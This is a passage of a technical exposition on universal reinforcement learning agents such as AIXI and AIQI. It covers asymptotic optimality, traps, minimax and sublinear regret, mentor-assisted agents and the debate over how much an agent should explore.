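**AIQI.** All the agents so far maintain a list of possible environments and plan within them. Practical reinforcement learning is often model-free, which means the agent learns directly how much reward tends to follow an action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), the first model-free agent with a proof of this kind. AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture to predict its return, the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, for each possible action. It takes the action with the highest predicted return,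 except that with a small probability $\tau$ it acts at random.

The agent learns the return of an action only $H$ steps later. It therefore keeps $N$ records of returns, with $N$ larger than $H$, and adds a return to each record once every $N$ steps. Each record starts at a different step, so that one of them is always ready for the next prediction.

AIQI comes within a chosen $\varepsilon$ of strong asymptotic optimality, meaning that with probability 1 its gap eventually stays below any level above $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent meets Kim and Lee's conditions if it acts at random once in 1,000 steps, rounds returns to 1,000 levels, looks 66 steps ahead and enters a return every 104 steps. The remaining error can't vanish because the agent never stops taking random actions.

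The proof also assumes that the agent's class of predictors contains the correct one. This is a demanding assumption because the returns depend on the agent's policy, which depends on its predictions. AIQI learns only from the returns that follow its actions, so if another policy controls those actions during a training period, AIQI learns how much reward follows an action under that policy. It may then act suboptimally on a history from which AIXI would have learnt to act optimally.

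Exploring by random single steps is also very slow. If a reward requires ten consecutive pulls of $\alpha$, and the agent otherwise prefers $\beta$, a random action rate of 1 in 1,000 produces that run about once in $10^{33}$ steps. BayesExp or a Thompson sampler would make the ten pulls deliberately.

### Several agents at once

In a game, each player's environment includes the other players. A Bayesian player learns to predict them if its prior gives positive weight to their policies, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when every player reasons about every other, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs a class of policies that meets it. If the players don't know the rules of the game, though, they may predict each other well and still never reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. Suppose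 each of two players has a dogmatic prior that gives high probability to hell after any change of action. Both keep to their actions, each predicts the other perfectly, and neither finds out that another action would earn more. If every player instead uses Thompson sampling, or another policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ they converge to an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing policy alone. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that limit-computable strategies can achieve this too.

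### Why there are no general rates of convergence

None of these theorems gives a number of steps after which an agent in AIXI's class is close to the optimum. Orseau's environments again show why no agent can have such a guarantee.

Suppose an agent in $\mu$ has reached step $k$ and the levers are working. Compare $\mu$ with an environment $\nu_k$ that has been the same so far, but where $\alpha$ leads to heaven from step $k$ on. The agent can't tell them apart until it pulls $\alpha$. Let $p$ be the share of the discount weight that the agent expects to be left when it pulls $\alpha$. In $\mu$, the agent earns 0.5 per step until the pull and almost nothing afterwards, so its gap is at least about $p/2$. In $\nu_k$, it earns 0.5 per step until the pull and 1 afterwards, so its gap is $(1-p)/2$. The two gaps add up to about 0.5 or more, so at least one must be about 0.25 or more.

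This holds for every $k$, and for randomising agents as well as deterministic ones. An agent that explores eagerly loses too much reward in $\mu$, while one that explores reluctantly reacts too slowly in $\nu_k$. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does well in each of these environments, but it takes longer when the change comes later. Since the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, it never knows whether it has reached that point.

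Convergence rates are possible in smaller classes, such as the ten deterministic candidates or Hutter's finite classes of ergodic processes. In AIXI's class, asymptotic optimality places no limit on how badly an agent can perform over any finite period. An agent that does nothing for $10^{100}$ steps and then starts Thompson sampling has the same guarantee as one that starts immediately.

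## Traps, regret and worst-case guarantees

Asymptotic optimality permits worse outcomes than a long delay. It compares the agent only with the best continuation of its own history, so an agent whose first action leads to hell counts as strongly asymptotically optimal in that environment, even if another first action would have led to heaven.

The criterion does more than overlook such accidents. The exploration it requires tends to cause them.

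### Why a curious agent comes to harm

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter prove this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their theorem applies to any event, though they have the agent's destruction in mind. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a computable plan of fixed length would cause it with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the result covers only situations that recur in a positive share of all steps.

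The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, that the agent's value does not approach 1 (the No Heaven Assumption). Rewards of 1 may occur infinitely often, as long as they don't come to fill nearly the whole effective horizon.

The proof applies Orseau's trick against AIXI to every plan at once. Suppose a red light comes on infinitely often, and the agent pulls $\beta$ under the red light exactly four times and never again. Consider an environment that copies the true one until the fifth such pull and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that pull, so it can't tell the two environments apart. Each time the light comes on in the copy, the agent could reach a value of 1 with one pull, but its own value stays below 1 by some margin, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore pull $\beta$ under the red light infinitely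 often. An induction extends this to plans of any length.

If each attempt causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of avoiding it in $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 10,000 attempts, that is about 0.00005.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent "incapacitated" if its own destruction is no longer accessible. They point out that mental hospitals keep pens from patients to put self-destruction out of reach, and that a person who can't reach anything dangerous can't do much else either. But the word may be too strong. An agent that keeps making backup copies of itself might eventually push the chance that any plan of a given length destroys them all below every fixed $\varepsilon$. Such an agent is incapacitated by the definition, although it has lost nothing it would want to keep. The theorem leaves open whether an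 agent will be destroyed or incapacitated, and when.

An asymptotically optimal agent also brings about every good event that stays within reach for long enough, but a trap can put the remaining ones out of reach.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Asymptotic optimality ignores lost opportunities. One alternative, which also needs no prior, is to judge a policy by its worst-case value from the first time step. The simplest version, maximin, ranks policies by their lowest value over all environments. But in one of those environments, hell, every policy gets zero reward, so all policies have the same lowest value.

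Minimax regret seems fairer because it doesn't count losses that no policy could have avoided. An agent's regret is the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the agent's own expected reward, so every policy has regret 0 in hell. Under this criterion, the best policy is the one whose largest regret over all environments is smallest.

A simple class of environments makes this criterion nearly trivial too. Each environment contains a hidden string of $m$ bits, one for each step of the agent's lifetime. At each step the agent chooses 0 or 1, trying to match the next bit. It earns 1 per step until its first error and 0 from then on. The policy that outputs the hidden string earns $m$ in total.

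Now let any policy face a string drawn by fair coin tosses. It gets the first $j$ bits right with probability $2^{-j}$, whatever it does, so its expected total reward is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}2^{-j}=1-2^{-m}<1$$

If a policy's total reward, averaged over all strings, is below 1, then its total reward must be below 1 for at least one string. For that string, the average reward per step is less than $1/m$, and the average regret is more than $1-1/m$. With a lifetime of 1,000 steps, every policy has a worst-case regret of more than 0.999 per step, out of a possible 1. All these environments are computable, because a program can contain any finite string.

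Every deterministic policy, including AIXI, has the largest possible worst-case regret, because some hidden string starts with the bit it doesn't choose. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step does slightly better. In any environment with two actions, it agrees with the best policy for the first $j$ steps with probability $2^{-j}$, so it earns at least that fraction of the best policy's expected reward at step $j$. Its total regret is at most $m-1+2^{-m}$. This equals the lower bound from the hidden strings, so no policy has a smaller worst-case regret.

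For ten steps, the coin-tosser's regret is 9.001 and AIXI's is 10. Under minimax regret, an agent that has pulled $\alpha$ nine times and received a reward of 1 each time must still toss a coin for the tenth pull, because any bias would increase its regret for some string. Few people would accept minimax regret as a definition of rational behaviour.

### Why regret grows with time

A weaker requirement is that the average regret per step shrinks to zero as the lifetime $m$ grows. Total regret then grows more slowly than $m$, which is called sublinear regret. This is the usual standard for learning algorithms and is achievable in many settings. With $k$ levers whose average rewards are fixed but unknown, good algorithms keep the worst-case regret to roughly $\sqrt{km}$. For ten levers and a million pulls, this is about 3,200, or 0.3 per cent of the largest possible reward.

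Traps can make sublinear regret in every environment impossible, even in a class of two environments. In the first, action $\alpha$ leads to hell and action $\beta$ to heaven, and the second reverses this. Over a lifetime of $m$ steps, an agent that starts with $\alpha$ with probability $p$ has regret $pm$ in the first environment and $(1-p)m$ in the second. These add up to $m$, so the agent's regret is at least $m/2$ in one of the two environments.

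Both environments have very short programs. A predictor's total error has a bound that depends only on the complexity of the true source, but an agent's regret can have no such bound. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI, said that there would be "no useful bounds" of this kind and that it was hard even to specify what a universally optimal agent should achieve.

### Environments that forgive

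Leike's thesis identifies a condition that restores sublinear regret. An environment $\mu$ is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h)\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[V^*_\mu(h)\big]\Big|\to 0$$

as the history $h$ gets longer. The first term is the value still attainable after a history of perfect play, and the second is the value still attainable after following some other policy $\pi$. In a recoverable environment, even the worst past behaviour eventually makes almost no difference to what the agent can still achieve.

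Leike proves that in such an environment, every agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret if the discount gives every step positive weight, these weights never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Asymptotic optimality means that the agent's value approaches the best value attainable from its own position, and recoverability makes that position almost as good as any other. The conditions on the discount extend this result from discounted value to undiscounted sums of reward. Without them, an asymptotically optimal agent could waste the steps that have no weight, or spend a constant share of its life on exploration.

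Recoverability depends on the discount as well as the environment. Suppose $\beta$ always gives a reward of 1, while $\alpha$ starts a 100-step detour without reward, after which everything is as before. With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent at the start of the detour has lost 63 per cent of the attainable value, whenever the detour starts. The environment is therefore not recoverable, even though the worst it contains is a delay. Leike suggests the discount $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$ instead, under which the horizon grows roughly as $\sqrt t$. The agent then loses about 39 per cent of the attainable value if the same detour starts at step 10,000, 5 per cent at step one million and 0.5 per cent at step 100 million.

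In an environment that isn't recoverable, an agent that knows the true environment can still have linear regret. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for two steps and then leads to hell, while another gives 0.7 forever. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first has value 0.75 and the second 0.7, so the optimal policy takes the first. Its undiscounted regret after $m$ steps is $0.7m-2$.

The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that pulls a worthless lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses only 20 rewards in a million steps, yet it is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

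### Assuming that there are no traps

Most regret guarantees depend on leaving traps out. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two common ways to do this. One is to assume that the agent can always get back to where it was. The other is to divide time into episodes, and either reset the environment after each one or measure regret afresh from wherever the previous episodes left the agent. If regret is measured afresh, falling into a trap counts against the agent for only one episode, because the next episode takes the trap as its starting point. Kosoy notes that algorithms with good guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter.

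This is acceptable if the failures happen in a simulator, but not if the agent controls a spaceship or performs surgery. Cohen, Catt and Hutter similarly object that while an algorithm that wrongly assumes normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse than expected, one that wrongly assumes there are no traps may fail catastrophically, because that assumption rules out catastrophes.

In Bayesian terms, the assumption gives every environment with a trap zero weight. No evidence can raise a weight from zero, so in this respect the assumption is more dogmatic than the dogmatic prior, which gives the harmless environments a small positive weight.

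### Asking a mentor

A mentor can supply knowledge that the agent can't safely collect on its own, and several theoretical agents rely on one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose Mentee, which acts like AIXI but leaves all exploration to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add a worst-case rule for the agent's own decisions. Kosoy proves an actual regret bound, but for a much smaller class of environments.

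| Agent | What the mentor must be like | Environments | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Follows one of the policies on the agent's list | All computable ones, with a bounded horizon | From its own position, the agent eventually earns at least what the mentor would |
| Pessimistic agent | The same, and trusted not to cause a disaster | A countable class that contains the true environment, with rewards above some positive minimum | The same, and the agent is probably never the first to cause an event of a given kind |
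| Delegative agent | Never enters a trap, and takes the best action with more than some minimum probability | A finite list of Markov decision processes, each with finitely many states | Low regret, measured from the start |

**Mentee** defers to the mentor with a probability that rises with how much it expects to learn about the environment and the mentor's policy. Since its initial uncertainty is finite, this probability goes to zero over time.

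As in a training period, a single harmless pull of $\beta$ by the mentor refutes the dogma "always pull $\alpha$". But if the mentor also always pulls $\alpha$, Mentee may do the same forever without violating the guarantee. The choice of mentor then plays much of the role that the choice of prior played before.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. The agents' prior gave each square an equal chance of being empty, a wall, a reward dispenser or a trap that deducts 30 reward per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where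 the traps were. But the result shows that a mentor can be useful without knowing how to earn rewards.

Mentee's guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality, because it compares the agent with the mentor from whatever position the agent has reached. If Mentee falls into hell, the mentor would get no reward there either, so the guarantee still holds. Mentee's exploration is as safe as the mentor's behavior, but a mistaken belief can still lead it into a trap when it acts on its own.

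**The pessimistic agent** deals with this second danger. It ranks environments by their current weights and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds a fixed share $b$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}_b$. The agent then follows the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_b}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$$

Suppose $\beta$ is certain to give a reward of 0.5 forever, while $\alpha$ leads to heaven with probability 0.92 and to hell with probability 0.08. AIXI pulls $\alpha$. An agent with $b = 0.9$ also pulls $\alpha$, because the environment with heaven has probability above 0.9 and is therefore the only one in its set. With $b = 0.95$ the set also includes the environment with hell, so the worst case for $\alpha$ is 0 and the agent pulls $\beta$.

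Such an agent would hardly ever learn anything new, so it sometimes asks the mentor to choose its action. At each step it samples an environment and a mentor policy from its current beliefs, and calculates what that policy would earn in that environment. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it asks. In the example, suppose the agent is sure the mentor would pull $\alpha$, and the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The agent then asks in 23 per cent of steps, and the mentor's first pull of $\alpha$ resolves its uncertainty. The agent also asks whenever every action has a worst-case value of 0.

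The safety theorem depends on the same kind of twin environment as the dogmatic prior. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, and let $\mu_E$ behave like the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then pay 0 forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, both predict the same percepts, so the ratio of their weights, $c_E$, never changes. If $b$ is close enough to 1, $\mathcal{M}_b$ always includes $\mu_E$, and causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then chooses something else or asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent is never the first to cause $E$, except through the mentor's choice, with probability at least

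$$1-\frac{1-b}{c_E\,w_\mu}$$

The agent's class only has to contain programs that could detect $E$. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even be able to. The theorem also implies that, if the class contains programs that can recognise actions the mentor would never take, then as $b$ approaches 1 the agent becomes almost certain never to take such an action.

How pessimistic the agent must be still depends on the prior. Suppose the shortest program for $\mu$ is 100 bits long and the twin's is 120 bits. A failure probability of at most 1 per cent then requires $1-b$ to be at most about $10^{-38}$. If the mentor first acts alone for long enough to raise the weight of $\mu$ to one half, $1-b=5\times10^{-9}$ is enough. The agent would have to be even more pessimistic with a universal machine on which the twin needs a much longer program.

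The theorem also applies to harmless novelties as well as bad ones. Reaching step one million is unprecedented too, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent has to ask the mentor what to do then. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent nevertheless needs to ask less and less often over time, and that it can still improve on its mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, the agent comes to prefer the first, however pessimistic it is.

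**The delegative agent** has a guarantee that stays meaningful when there are traps, because Kosoy measures regret from the start. The mentor, or "advisor", makes this possible, as the pair of environments with heaven and hell swapped illustrates. The advisor never enters a trap, so it pulls $\beta$ in the first environment and $\alpha$ in the second. The agent delegates its first decision, sees which lever the advisor pulls, and then knows which environment it is in. Delegating this one decision reduces its regret from at least $m/2$ in one of the environments to 0 in both.

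In general, the agent occasionally draws a hypothesis at random and plans by it. It takes the planned action only if every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. The bound on the average regret is proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls by a factor of ten and the agent delegates ten times as many times, which is a smaller share of its steps.

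This bound doesn't depend on a prior and holds for every hypothesis in the class, but it is useful only when the class is small. The bound grows with the number of hypotheses $N$ at least as fast as $N^{1.5}$. With 1,000 hypotheses, even ignoring all other factors, it is informative only when $1-\gamma$ is below $10^{-18}$. It gives no guarantee for AIXI's infinite class.

### Sets of priors

Another way to avoid choosing a single prior is to use a set of priors and judge each policy by its value under the worst one. This works only if the set is small. The set of all universal priors includes some that put nearly all their weight on hell. Every policy is worth almost nothing under these priors, so all policies have the same worst case, as with maximin.

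AIXI's mixture provides a natural smaller set because its probabilities can add up to less than 1. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating it as ignorance. The mixture then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures. They calculate a policy's value with the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the expected value, which here equals the lowest expected value over the set.

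The interpretation can change an agent's decisions. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 ends the interaction with probability one half each time and otherwise pays 2. The discount is $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. If the end means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better choice.

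Nothing changes for standard AIXI, though, because its possible rewards start at 0. The worst continuation is therefore a reward of 0 forever, which is worth as much as death, so standard AIXI is already a worst-case agent with respect to the missing probability. This doesn't help against a dogmatic prior, because the dogmatic environment assigns definite probabilities to hell and leaves no missing probability to reinterpret. The set also comes from a single universal mixture, so the choice of machine matters as much as before. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and that one could instead look for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability.

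In 2025, Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy derived regret bounds for robust decision-making with imprecise probabilities. Such results can weaken the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. But they can't give sublinear regret in a class that contains both the environment where $\alpha$ leads to hell and its mirror image, unless the agent has another source of information.

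### How much should an agent explore?

Without a mentor, somebody still has to decide how much risk the agent takes to learn. Some readers of Leike and Hutter's paper proposed a minimum rate of exploration for every agent, whatever its prior. This rate should be higher than that of a dogmatic AIXI, which survives but learns too little, and lower than that of an agent that tries everything, which would learn everything but might not survive.

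The proposal works well against the dogma "always pull $\alpha$" if $\beta$ is harmless. An agent that acts at random once in 1,000 steps pulls $\beta$ about once in 2,000 steps, and the first pull shows that the threat is false.

However, the same agent also pulls $\beta$ about once in 2,000 steps if $\beta$ does lead to hell. An agent that acts randomly at any constant rate eventually carries out every plan of fixed length that it keeps getting the opportunity to try. It therefore suffers the fate that Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe, even without the No Heaven Assumption.

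If the exploration rate falls over time, it can become too low for the agent to learn. Suppose the agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and a hidden reward is available only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over its whole life, the agent explores at these steps only once on average, since $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\dots = 1$, and with probability about 0.29 it never explores at any of them.

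On the opposing view, an agent should explore exactly as much as a good prior recommends. Suppose the agent knows that $\alpha$ pays 0.25 on average, and that $\beta$ either pays 0.5 forever or leads to hell. Trying $\beta$ is worthwhile if the probability of hell is below one half. If that probability is 1 per cent, the agent should try $\beta$ at once, and a single pull is enough to find out which it is. If it is 99 per cent, the agent should never try $\beta$, so no fixed rate of exploration is right in both cases.

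Cohen, Catt and Hutter also defend an agent that stops exploring. In their example, one action always pays 0.5, and another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The prior probability that this step never comes is one half, and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay is 102/103. Trying it again is then worth at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first action, so the agent never tries it again.

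The reply is that the dogmatic agent also explores exactly as much as its prior recommends. A minimum exploration rate was supposed to protect designers from choosing a bad prior, and telling them to use a good one doesn't help if they can't recognise it. Some methods for safe exploration allow only actions from which the agent can probably return, but the agent needs a prior to estimate that probability.

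Which side is right depends on the environment. In a recoverable environment, forced exploration does little harm in the long run and gives some protection against a bad prior, so the case for it is strong. Where mistakes can be fatal, exploring may be more dangerous than the error it is meant to correct. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes how one author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't jump, though it bothered him that he might be missing out forever.

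Children explore a great deal, but their parents have removed nearly all the traps from their surroundings, so the children may break an arm but not their neck. To do this, the parents must already know which falls are fatal.
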